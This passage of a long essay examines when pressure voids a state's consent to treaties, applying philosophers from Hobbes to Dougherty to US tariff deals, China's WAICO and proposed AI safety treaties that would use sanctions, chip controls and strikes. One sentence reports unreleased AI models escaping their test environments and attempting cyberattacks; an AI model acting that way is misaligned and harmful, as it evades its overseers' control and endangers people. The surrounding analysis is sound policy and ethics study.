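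In a second round on 25 November, the US Trade Representative found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce, and proposed further tariffs. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) describes these as capped at the levels in existing trade deals. The proposed tariff for Malaysia was up to 18 per cent, but it could rise to 25 per cent if Washington found Malaysia's commitments under the 2025 agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Johari replied that Malaysia would negotiate to keep its total tariff within the 19 per cent it had been promised.

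The minister who had called the agreement null and void in March was relying on it in November, and the United States was using it to judge Malaysia's conduct even though Malaysia had never ratified it. Johari's legal position would be weak even if the agreement were in force. Article 7.4 lets either party impose additional tariffs "to remedy unfair trade practices", which is the purpose of Section 301. Malaysia's main gain was the 19 per cent rate, and the text gave no firm guarantee of it. This is probably the most serious inequality in the agreement, although the clause that creates it is reciprocal in form.

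Cambodia's government has stayed publicly content with the agreement. Its deputy prime minister, Sun Chanthol, told an American diplomat in July that it would make business more predictable, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia, U.S. Discuss Trade and Investment Cooperation* (2026). He later announced that Cambodia, Bangladesh, Malaysia and Indonesia could export set quantities of clothing made with American materials to the United States duty-free for three years. In November Cambodia too faced a proposed tariff of 18 per cent, Kiripost's *US Pledges to Strengthen Ties with Cambodia Amid Imposing New 18% Tariff* reports. The government may be sincere, but one in its position would have reason to sound pleased even if it were not.

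### The same tests applied to WAICO

China would presumably not accept that the founding text of its own AI organisation could be an unequal treaty, but the tests apply whoever drafted the text. On imposition, no public report describes China threatening states that stayed out. In the case of the Malaysian and Cambodian agreements, by contrast, the weaker government itself published the penalty it faced for not signing.

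The better test of whether an agreement was imposed is whether a state was threatened, and on the evidence so far WAICO passes that test. A critic could point to dependence instead, since Laos, one of the founders, owes a large share of its foreign debt to Chinese lenders, and its ministers would not need a threat to see the risk in refusing. But if dependence alone counted as imposition, almost any agreement between a large creditor and a small debtor would fail, as would most agreements that the United States makes with its allies. A critic has to apply the same standard to WAICO and to the American agreements.

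The content test is harder to apply without the text of the founding agreement. A multilateral text normally gives every member the same duties, which would make WAICO look more balanced than a bilateral deal. But identical duties could still have unequal effects, as Communists argued about the commercial treaty of 1946. The relevant clauses are those on voting, on who appoints the organisation's head and pays for its budget, and on any duty to adopt common technical standards. Standards written around Chinese models would place no burden on China and could tie other members to Chinese suppliers. It would also matter whether China, as host, accepted a duty to share models or computing power or only expressed an intention to do so.

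## When a threat defeats consent: the philosophical accounts

Lawyers who argue about Article 52 and critics of unequal treaties both assume that a forced promise is defective, but they say little about why. A government under threat still reads the text, weighs its options and signs, so it has arguably chosen the lesser evil, as people often do. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether such a choice binds the person who makes it.

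### Hobbes and Locke on extorted promises

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), thought that a promise made out of fear can be binding. He imagined a captive who promises an enemy a ransom in exchange for his life, where no government rules either of them. The captive receives his life now and owes money later, so the arrangement is a contract like any other. Hobbes held that a person may lawfully promise, out of fear, anything he may lawfully do without an obligation, and that he may not break a lawful promise. Nothing forbids the captive from giving an enemy money, so his promise to do so is valid.

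Hobbes applied this to states. He argued that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear has to keep it, unless a new and just cause of fear arises to renew the war. The prince cannot cite the army on his border when he signed as a reason to break the peace, because that army did not stop him from promising.

Hobbes's doctrine protects strong states less than this suggests. He held that where no common power enforces agreements, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that neither side has yet performed. A promise to pay ransom escapes this rule because the captor has already performed his part by sparing the captive. A treaty in which both sides promise future conduct would be much easier to void. Hobbes also thought that nobody can give up the right to resist a violent attack, so a promise not to defend oneself is always void.

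John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that extorted promises do not bind. A robber who holds a dagger to a householder's throat and makes him seal deeds to his estate gets no title to it, and neither does an unjust conqueror with a sword. Locke compared a forced promise to a horse taken by force. The taker must return the horse, and someone who forces a promise must release the victim from it. Otherwise, the victim may decide for himself whether to perform it. Locke reasoned that promises bind under the law of nature, and that a violation of that law cannot create an obligation under it.

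Locke treated an extorted promise as a deliberate act that gives the wrongdoer no right, like handing a purse to an armed thief. He held that no one can acquire a right by doing wrong, so only force "without right" releases the victim. On his account, the victor in a just war may claim reparation from those who fought on the other side, but may not claim their country. His limit to wrongful force is close to Article 52, which voids treaties only for unlawful force.

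Locke has the better argument about the ransom. Even if the captive may lawfully pay, it does not follow that the captor has a right to the money. But Hobbes held that nothing is unjust where there is no common power, so he could reply that the captor has not done the wrong on which Locke's argument depends. Their underlying disagreement was therefore about whether parties without a common government can wrong each other, and both thought that states were such parties. Now that states have agreed in the UN Charter not to use force, Hobbes's premise is hard to maintain for invasions, but it is easier to maintain for economic pressure, where states have agreed on much less.

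Making extorted promises binding has mixed practical effects. If they do not bind, a captive has little to offer his captor, which was also Burlamaqui's worry about peace treaties. But enforcing them makes threats more rewarding, because the coercer can demand performance for years instead of taking only what is available at the time. This second effect should matter more for agreements that consist almost entirely of future conduct, such as a duty to align export controls.

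### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern work on the subject starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another into not doing something if and only if:

1. the first party aims to keep the second from doing it
2. the first party communicates a claim to the second
3. the claim indicates that the first party will respond to the act with a consequence that makes it less attractive than not acting
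4. the second party finds the claim credible
5. the second party does not do the thing
6. part of its reason is to make that consequence less likely

The fifth condition means that a government that defies a threat has not suffered coercion, only an attempt at it.

These conditions do not separate threats from ordinary offers. A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her unless she hands over her valuables. A salesman tells a customer that she will get a holiday if she pays and not otherwise. Both attach an unwelcome result to refusing. The difference lies in how that result compares with a baseline, meaning the situation the recipient would be in, or ought to be in, without the proposal. The passer-by would normally keep her valuables and come to no harm, so the robber is threatening to make her worse off than her baseline. The salesman is making an offer, because a customer who refuses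 goes without the holiday, as she normally would anyway.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean either what one would predict or what one may rightly demand. In one of his examples, an owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines diverge, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

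That solution gives odd results in commerce. A merchant who raises prices leaves regular customers worse off than before, and they would prefer the old prices as a baseline. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that such a merchant merely makes a poorer offer, according to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his work.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, a proposal is coercive if it meets two conditions:

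- The proposer indicates that, if the recipient refuses, he will make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which usually means violating the recipient's rights.
- The recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in.

The word "ought" is easily left out. *Payment in challenge studies*, which discusses paying volunteers in medical research, gives as its first condition for coercion that the proposal leaves the subject worse off than they "would otherwise be". On that wording, the merchant might be coercing his customers. Wertheimer himself allowed for several baselines and thought the choice depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. A judge with precedents to follow can probably manage that flexibility, but two governments in a dispute would each pick the baseline that suited them.

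Pallikkathayil (2011), in *The Possibility of Choice*, asked what is wrong with a mugger's demand instead of trying to define coercion. In an interview with Marshall, in *rethinking the formula of humanity*, she explained that the mugger wrongfully removes an option the victim is entitled to, keeping both her money and her life. Handing over money normally gives the other person permission to have it, but without that option, the victim's doing so gives the mugger no such permission. Pallikkathayil calls the power to change people's rights and duties by consenting or promising "normative authority". On her account, consent lacks its normal effect if the other party, by threatening to do something wrong, removes an option the person was entitled to have when deciding.

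In *Workplace Coercion* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan illustrates the limits of this account with a man who will sell his kidney to a dying patient for $5,000. In a sense, he too says "your money or your life", but the patient was never entitled to the kidney, so the seller threatens no wrong and the payment is valid. Flanigan adds that some egalitarians might disagree.

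### One bargain under different threats

Suppose that Tom grows apples in a remote valley with no court. His neighbour Ruth wants him to promise to sell only through her for ten years, and says she will burn his orchard if he refuses. Tom believes her and signs because of the threat. The table applies the five accounts to this bargain, in row 1, and to four variations. Rows 2 and 3 each change one fact in row 1, row 4 changes one fact in row 3, and row 5 changes one fact in row 4.

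| What happens if Tom refuses | Hobbes | Locke | Nozick | Wertheimer | Pallikkathayil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth burns the orchard | Promise binds | Promise does not bind | Coercion | Coercion | Consent fails |
| Ruth burns a single crate | Binds | Does not bind | Coercion | No coercion | Consent fails |
| Ruth stops driving his apples to market, a favour she never promised, and he loses as much as in the fire | Binds | Binds | Coercion | No coercion | Consent stands |
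| The same, but she had promised to drive them | Binds | Unclear | Coercion | Coercion | Consent fails |
| The same, but another driver would take them for slightly more | Binds | Unclear | Coercion | No coercion | Consent fails |

Wertheimer's account is the only one on which it matters that Tom could reasonably refuse and lose the crate. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, sees no need for such a threshold. On his view, consent is normally invalid if someone gives it only because refusing carries a penalty, and has a legitimate complaint about how that penalty changes the incentives. He would set a higher bar for someone who cites a threat as an excuse for harming another person. His view of consent seems right for two neighbours, since Ruth should not get a ten-year contract out of a small wrong merely because Tom could have been braver. Wertheimer's threshold makes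 more sense for treaties, because a government could often find some minor wrong in a long negotiation to cite against the treaty.

In the third row Tom's loss is the same as in the first, but Ruth may stop doing favours whenever she likes. Nozick's account still counts this as coercion, because Tom expected the lifts to continue and prefers that baseline. Dougherty gives a similar pair of cases, in which a customer demands entry to a struggling club's VIP area and makes a threat that would lose the club $1,000. In the first case he threatens to stop coming, and in the second he threatens to spread false rumours. The owner faces the same loss and acts just as voluntarily in both, but Dougherty thinks the consent is valid only in the first. If he is right, pressure alone does not invalidate consent. This is a serious problem for the view that grave economic pressure alone can void a treaty,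 and it supports the rule that the threat must also be unlawful.

Ruth's earlier promise changes the verdict under Wertheimer's and Pallikkathayil's accounts because she is now threatening to do something wrong. Locke wrote only about force, so his text does not settle the cases in the last two rows, although his point that nobody should gain a right by doing wrong seems to cover a broken promise.

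Blackmail is a harder case for accounts based on entitlement. Suppose Ruth threatens only to tell Tom's customers, truthfully, about his old conviction for fraud. She is entitled to tell them, but demanding a contract for her silence still looks wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen White's explanation is that the blackmailer makes the victim responsible for whether the blackmailer acts, a burden the victim often shouldn't have to bear. If he is right, it matters whether the demand is related to what the stronger party would withhold. The encyclopedia mentions governments that make highway funding conditional on states passing particular laws. A tariff that depends on a small state's position on AI rules would be suspect for the same reason, even if the tariff were lawful by itself.

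### Hard circumstances, third parties and exploitation

Now suppose that Ruth threatens nothing. A storm has washed out the road, only her lorry can get through, and she asks the normal fare. Tom has no acceptable alternative, but Ruth has taken nothing from him. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* considers a desperate patient who accepts unwelcome conditions on joining a drug trial because no other treatment exists, and concludes that such a choice can still be voluntary. Serena Olsaretti would disagree. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. But even if Tom's choice was involuntary in her sense, voiding the agreement would only take away his way of getting the apples out, so need by itself is a poor reason to treat consent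 as invalid.

The case is different if Ruth wrecked the road. David Zimmerman, who argued in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) that offers can coerce, imagined a destitute person on an island where the only prospective employer pays a pittance and stops anyone from building boats. The job is better than starving, but Zimmerman would compare it with what the worker could get if the employer did not interfere, and by that standard the offer is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement may be mostly verbal, because one could equally say that the employer coerces by preventing the boats and then exploits the result. Either way, the employer should not get credit for relieving a need he created, and neither should a government that offers relief from its own unlawful tariff.

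Pressure can also come from a third party. Suppose Ruth's brother threatens to burn the orchard unless Tom signs with Ruth, who has threatened nobody. Dougherty uses two cases to show that no simple rule covers third-party threats. In the first, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she asks the bystander to do it. Her consent is valid because, given a threat that neither of them can stop, she wants the teapot smashed. In the second, the bully will smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. The request alone satisfies the bully, so she has no wish to be pinched, and a stranger who knows this would wrong her by pinching her.

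Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, focuses instead on what the recipient of consent owes the victim. On this account, consent is valid if the victim's options include everything the recipient has a duty to offer and exclude any autonomy-reducing options the recipient has a duty not to offer. Some rule of this kind seems necessary because, as Enoch (2024) points out in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, people consent against morally problematic backgrounds all the time.

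Russia never told Ukraine to sign the minerals agreement with the United States, so for this purpose the invasion resembles the storm more than the brother's threat, although a wrongdoer caused the invasion. On Gerver's reasoning, whether Ukraine's consent was valid would depend on what the United States already owed it. If the United States owed continued military aid, making that aid depend on minerals removed an option that Ukraine should have had. If it owed nothing, Ukraine's consent can stand even though its need was desperate. The Nicaragua judgment leads to roughly the same conclusion.

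In exploitation, a party consents to an agreement and benefits from it, but the terms are unfair. If Ruth demands half the crop for driving across the damaged road, Tom still does better than if the apples rot. She keeps most of the gain only because he has nobody else to ask. Hobbes would have seen no injustice in this, since he thought the just value of a thing is whatever the parties are content to give for it. Joan McGregor, by contrast, would call it coercion if the weaker party depends on the stronger, who can influence whether the weaker suffers serious harm and chooses to take advantage of this. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, similarly objects to coercion because it creates asymmetries of power, and extends the account to exploitation and withholding aid.

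McGregor and Lovett are right that unequal power is objectionable in both cases, but the victims usually want different remedies. Someone who signed a contract under threat of arson wants to be rid of it, while someone who paid half a crop for transport wants to keep the transport and pay less. Most weak states with one-sided technology agreements probably also want to keep them on better terms, which is another reason to prefer renegotiation, as in Article 55 of China's Common Programme, to treating such agreements as void.

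### Does a state have a will to overbear?

Frankfurt thought a coercive threat arouses such a powerful desire to avoid the penalty that it moves the victim to act whether or not the victim wants to or thinks it reasonable. This may describe a person with a gun to his head, but not a cabinet that takes legal advice, compares tariff schedules and sends a bill to parliament. If coercion required overpowering the victim's will in this way, almost the only way to coerce a state would be to terrorise its leader, as the Germans did with Hácha.

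According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few other philosophers accept that requirement. Wertheimer and Pallikkathayil focus on options and entitlements, and states have both. A government can lose the option of both refusing a treaty and keeping its territory, even if all its ministers stay calm. This is easier to accept given what Pallikkathayil says in Marshall's interview, that the mugger's victim really does act and that the harm lies in the victim's relations with others, not in her psychology.

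A more troublesome difference is that a government may not fear the same things as its people. Ministers can lose their jobs over something the public hardly notices, or remain comfortable during an embargo that closes factories. Hobbes saw a similar gap between sovereigns and their subjects. He described sovereigns as living in "the state and posture of gladiators", with their weapons always pointed at each other, but thought their subjects escaped the misery of individuals without a government because the sovereigns upheld their subjects' industry. A trade embargo takes away that protection because it works by damaging the subjects' industry.

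A case from Dougherty suggests that a minister can be coerced into signing even when only other people are threatened. A terrorist will set off a bomb in a distant city unless a farmer agrees to let the terrorist pinch him. The explosion would not violate the farmer's own rights, but he can still complain that the terrorist made it depend on his answer, and his consent is invalid. A trade minister who signs to save clothing workers from an unlawful tariff is in a similar position. This argument supports the wide reading of the Vienna Convention better than the comparison between tariffs and bombs does, because it does not require classifying tariffs as force.

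A threat need not be explicit. Dougherty thinks consent is invalid if someone gives it only because the other person has a reputation for smashing the glasses of those who refuse. A state's consent could be invalid in the same way if it joins an arrangement because it has watched a great power punish others for refusing. But the punishment it expects must be one it could legitimately complain about. Fear that a creditor will stop making new loans would not normally invalidate consent, however real the fear.

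### Whether a government can consent for its people

Locke thought that many writers had "mistaken the force of arms for the consent of the people". He argued that a government has no right to obedience from people who have not freely consented to it. People can give that consent only if they are free to choose their government, or at least live under standing laws to which they or their representatives have freely agreed. He also argued that a people cannot authorise its governors to do injustice, because it never had that power itself.

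International law is much less demanding than Locke's standard and normally lets whoever governs a country bind it. If Locke's standard applied, the rulers of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates could not have committed their people to anything in Pax Silica, nor could the rulers of Laos and Cuba in WAICO. Neither the United States nor China is likely to adopt a test that disqualifies so many of its partners.

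There are better reasons to resist the strict version. People under an unaccountable government need trade, vaccines and peace, and they would get less of each if no foreign state could rely on their government's promises. The strict version would also give powerful states an excuse to ignore treaties with governments they disliked. It is more reasonable to accept such a government's signature for ordinary purposes but treat it as weak evidence of what the people want. The weakness of that evidence matters most when an agreement imposes long-lasting burdens or is hard to leave.

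A people may therefore fail to consent even when no foreign state applies pressure, for example when a ruler gladly joins an arrangement that supplies tools for watching dissidents. By contrast, an elected government under severe threat has authority to speak for its people but lacks options they were entitled to have. Elections do not entirely remove doubt about whether a people consented, as the Philippine protests over the Pax Silica hub illustrate. Whether a people's later silence could amount to tacit consent is a separate dispute.

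### For and against treating states like persons

Hobbes and Locke each applied his account of promises to both individuals and princes, and there is a good argument for doing so. The rule that states must keep their promises itself owes much to an analogy with individuals. Locke believed that promises bind princes as firmly as anyone else, and that extorted promises bind nobody. A government that insists on the duty to keep treaties but rejects the conditions under which promises bind should have a reason for doing so.

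States are far less equal than persons, and this difference strengthens the case for protection. Hobbes began from the rough equality of individuals, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. Among states, the same few repeatedly negotiate from the stronger position, so a small state can't count on its good bargains to make up for its bad ones.

Other differences weaken the case. Among individuals, rules about duress work because a court can examine the threat, cancel the promise and order the property returned. Locke admitted that the conquered have "no court, no arbitrator on earth to appeal to", and can only appeal to heaven, by which he meant taking up arms when they are able. Without a court, a state that declares its own promise void is acting as judge in its own case.

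The most awkward difficulty is that states disagree about what they are entitled to. Pallikkathayil told Marshall that without just political institutions, our rights are indeterminate, people can reasonably disagree about how the rules apply, and nobody can be sure that others will respect their rights. She was talking about individuals, but all three problems are worse between states. Her account and Wertheimer's both work well where an entitlement is fairly settled, such as a state's territory or a tariff limit promised in a treaty. They give much less guidance on whether a state has any claim to another's market or chips, because the governments involved disagree about the baseline.

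## The case for pressing states to join an AI safety agreement

Some writers on AI safety argue that if one state outside an agreement could cause a catastrophe for all the others, its refusal to join concerns them too, and they are entitled to press it.

Everyday cases support this. Suppose Tom, the apple grower, owns a dam above the valley, and it may be about to burst. His neighbours want him to sign a contract that lets them inspect it and lower the water, and they will block the road to his orchard until he does. Most people would not expect them to wait for his free consent. But that does not mean he consents freely when he signs.

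### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that regards AI as a threat to human survival. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and their treaty would stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

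They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that many experts put the risk at about that level. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They say the halt has to cover every country because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

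The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, each party would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

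The draft agreement has no article on how a state joins. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, "even if some are reluctant", because of their influence and their lead in AI. The two powers would first offer security and access to AI infrastructure, then impose economic sanctions if these failed. The coalition would bring other potential AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

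A state that stayed out would lose access to most advanced hardware. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-parties. Other advanced chips could go to non-parties only with the coalition's authorisation. The commentary calls the right to make and own chips "a positive incentive to join". Non-parties could still rent computing power in member countries, though the commentary suggests ending such rentals too if necessary.

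Article XII goes further by allowing any party to sabotage a state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. This applies whether or not the state has joined the treaty. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and it may not be used to take territory or change a regime. But under Article II, unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. A non-party that trained a national language model as large as DeepSeek-V3 could therefore become a target even if it had no intention of building superintelligence.

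Leaving would be hard. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and Article XII would still apply after it left. A state that already owned chips and factories when it joined would leave worse off. Scher and colleagues defend these barriers by arguing that one withdrawal could start a race.

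The main limits on AI training would bind every party, including the two that lead the coalition, but power over the agreement would be very unequal:

| Matter | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Founding members, each with a veto | No seat unless the Council admits them |
| Approval of medium-sized training runs | Inspectors from either can refuse, in any member country | No say over runs elsewhere |
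| Inspection of a suspected site | Either can block it | Can request it |
| Information the coalition collects | Receive all of it | No equivalent right |
| Amendments | Take effect once the Council agrees | Can only recommend them |
| Regular budget | Pay for all of it | Pay nothing |

The rule on amendments matters most for consent. By joining, a state would agree to the current text and to any amendments the United States and China later agreed on. A state that objected to an amendment could leave only by giving up its chips.

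### Withholding chips, throttling trade

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a narrower kind of pressure, a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar states from importing advanced AI chips unless their domestic AI regulation was certified. Governments would first regulate their own companies' largest training runs, with advance notice, safety tests and audits of data centres. A new International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor and certify these national regimes. A registry would give each chip a unique identifier, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said.

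Belfield thinks this could work because few companies make the necessary parts. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The plan also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield admits there would be much less reason to adopt it if better algorithms or distributed training removed that need.

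This pressure is easier to defend than a general trade sanction, because the condition concerns the danger of the chips being withheld. A state would have to show that it could supervise powerful chips before it bought them, much as a buyer of explosives has to show a licence. It would not have to join a political bloc, and its conduct would be judged by an agency rather than by two rival governments. But Belfield pairs the scheme with a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the frontier training runs, and agreements with adversaries would come only in the last phase. States outside the project could then have to regulate to get chips while its members built the most powerful systems. Belfield replies that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or a single state.

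Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a deal that slows both countries, because China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. The article followed calls by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow frontier development, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib had recommended collaboration in response to Chinese advances. They still want a joint arrangement, but now think the United States may need a threat to get one.

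A simple inequality shows how such a threat is supposed to work. Let *s* be the value to China of a mutual slowdown, *r* the value of racing on, *c* the cost that American trade restrictions would impose, and *p* the probability that Washington would carry out its threat. China should accept if

*s* > *r* − *pc*.

Without a threat, *pc* is zero and China accepts only if it prefers slowing down anyway. The United States can change the result by making the deal better, which raises *s*, or by making refusal worse, which raises *pc*. A deal that froze the American lead would have a low *s*, so it would need a very large threat.

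The threat also has to be credible, and carrying it out would hurt the United States. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have all earned more revenue in China than in the United States, and that China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare earth supply. When American tariffs raised the cost of Chinese goods, companies rerouted their supply chains to avoid them. All of this lowers *p*, *c* or both.

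Analysts also disagree about whether a threat is necessary. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each country. If so, *s* exceeds *r* without any pressure, and each side mainly needs assurance that the other will stop too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is less hopeful, arguing that Beijing's priorities come mainly from fear of falling further behind and that Washington cannot get good-faith cooperation just by wishing for it. A column in Townhall (2026) claims that the first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, produced nothing because the United States had no leverage. That is possible, but a lack of trust, which threats would not fix, would explain the failure equally well.

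China can retaliate, so its signature would be better evidence of consent than that of a small state facing pressure from both the United States and China. A small state can now join both camps or play one off against the other. It would lose both options if the two powers led a single coalition, as Scher and colleagues propose.

### Is state consent needed at all?

The theory that best supports pressing holdouts predates these proposals. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) reject the idea that an international institution is legitimate if and only if states agreed to create it.

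They argue that state consent is not enough to make an institution legitimate, because many governments violate their citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. Counting only the consent of democracies would not solve the problem. A weak democracy's participation in the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary", since it would suffer serious costs by staying out, and people generally think that consent must be substantially voluntary to confer legitimacy.

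They also do not think every state's consent is necessary, because a unanimity rule would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. Even a democracy's refusal need not count for much. If a democratic state were waging an unjust war, its opposition would hardly discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars. A democracy racing towards superintelligence would be in a similar position if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger.

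Buchanan and Keohane respond to the objection that requiring consent protects weak states from strong ones. They argue that weak states are the majority in multilateral institutions and generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside these institutions than from powerful states dominating them.

This argument gives only limited support to the draft superintelligence agreement. Weak states would have no votes on its Executive Council, so their numbers would not protect them. Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights, and suggest that states might periodically reaffirm its treaties. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but the parties would not vote there on whether to continue. Their theory also concerns institutions that generally do not use coercive power, whereas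 this coalition could authorise sanctions and would permit military strikes. The argument is a good reason not to give every holdout a veto, but it does not show that two governments may rule the rest.

Buchanan and Keohane's argument also does not support treating pressured accession as consent. They cite the weak state's lack of choice to show that its signature cannot make an institution legitimate. If they are right, a coalition that used sanctions to collect 150 signatures would still have to show on other grounds that it deserved obedience.

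The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that the international political community needs state consent to be legitimate. He starts from cosmopolitan and democratic principles, but asks how far they can be realized in a world where states remain central, and how the system of state consent would have to change. On this view, weak states lack fair conditions in which to agree, and the remedy is to improve those conditions while still asking for their agreement. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, replies that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are undemocratic and states did not agree to them under free and fair conditions.

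If extinction is a real possibility, a strict requirement of consent seems hard to defend, because any government could expose everyone to the risk by refusing. But Lefkowitz claims only "some legitimacy", which may be enough for a temporary ban on the most dangerous training runs. A lasting system in which some states make rules for others needs more legitimacy, and Christiano's demand for agreement on fair terms seems right for such a system.

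### Justified pressure without consent

The danger might justify the roadblock against Tom in two ways. Perhaps he has no right to use the road while his dam threatens the people who live along it. Then his neighbours aren't threatening to wrong him, and on accounts like Wertheimer's and Pallikkathayil's, his signature is real consent. Or perhaps he still has that right, but the emergency outweighs it. Then his neighbours are justified, but they still take away an option he was entitled to have, so his signature gives them no new rights over him. He has to let them lower the water because people might drown, whether or not he signed a contract.

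In the second case, his duty covers the dam and ends when someone repairs it. If the contract also gave his neighbours a permanent vote on how he runs the orchard, the flood would not entitle them to enforce that clause. They might also owe him compensation for the apples that rotted behind the roadblock.

A state that joined the superintelligence agreement under sanctions could have a similar limited duty. Training a dangerous model might be wrong whatever the state had signed. But that would not oblige it to accept every later amendment, or to surrender its chip factories if it left after the danger had passed. The coalition would need the state's valid consent to impose those duties.

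Even on the narrow reading of the Vienna Convention, the draft's military clause creates a legal problem that its sanctions do not. Scher and colleagues present Protective Actions, their term for the sabotage and strikes allowed by Article XII, as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of the threat may require acting first. But Article 51 concerns armed attack, and lawyers who allow a state to strike first usually require that an attack be imminent. A training run that might eventually lead to a dangerous system would be very hard to classify as an imminent attack. The parties also cannot settle the matter among themselves, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent.

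If the threat was unlawful, a state that joined because of it could argue that its accession was void. It would have better evidence than Iceland had in its complaint about the Royal Navy, since the threat would be written into the treaty. But it would still have to prove that the threat caused it to join, and the threat in the article applies to states that pursue superintelligence, not to those that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left the threat implicit, as similar agreements often do. They made it explicit because they think clarity strengthens deterrence and lets them write in limits against abuse. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but making the threat explicit also makes the resulting accessions easier to challenge.

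### What necessity can support

Necessity justifies putting more pressure on some states than on others. A country with large data centres or a vital part of the chip supply chain could defeat a halt by staying out. Countries with neither could not build superintelligence soon, and denying them chips would keep them unable to build it whether or not they joined. Their membership would still help inspectors find hidden clusters and restricted research. That justifies asking them to admit inspectors, but hardly justifies sanctions severe enough to damage their economies.

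The privileges of the United States and China need a separate argument. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", since no AI agreement can work without both countries, and that an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt quickly. They would allow other states on the Council and let governments negotiate who gets a seat. They also point out that the leading states would make sacrifices too, since the United States would give up its technological lead.

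These replies explain why each of the two would insist on a veto before it stopped its own companies, but not why no other party should have a veto over amendments or a right to leave if the terms change. Speed is a weak reason, because the coalition's director could already change the technical limits at once in an emergency, for up to thirty days. Requiring most parties to approve any lasting change to the treaty would hardly endanger the halt.

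The Council's vetoes also protect its members from enforcement. Council decisions require consensus, and the draft does not exclude a member from decisions about its own conduct, so China or the United States could apparently block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each would run its own verification effort and could take Protective Actions alone, but a small state could do little about a violation by either. This inequality works against the treaty's purpose, because those two countries are the most likely to build superintelligence.

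Someone also has to decide how great the danger is. In September 2026, neither the United States nor China, which would lead the coalition, accepted the case for a slowdown, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the risk.

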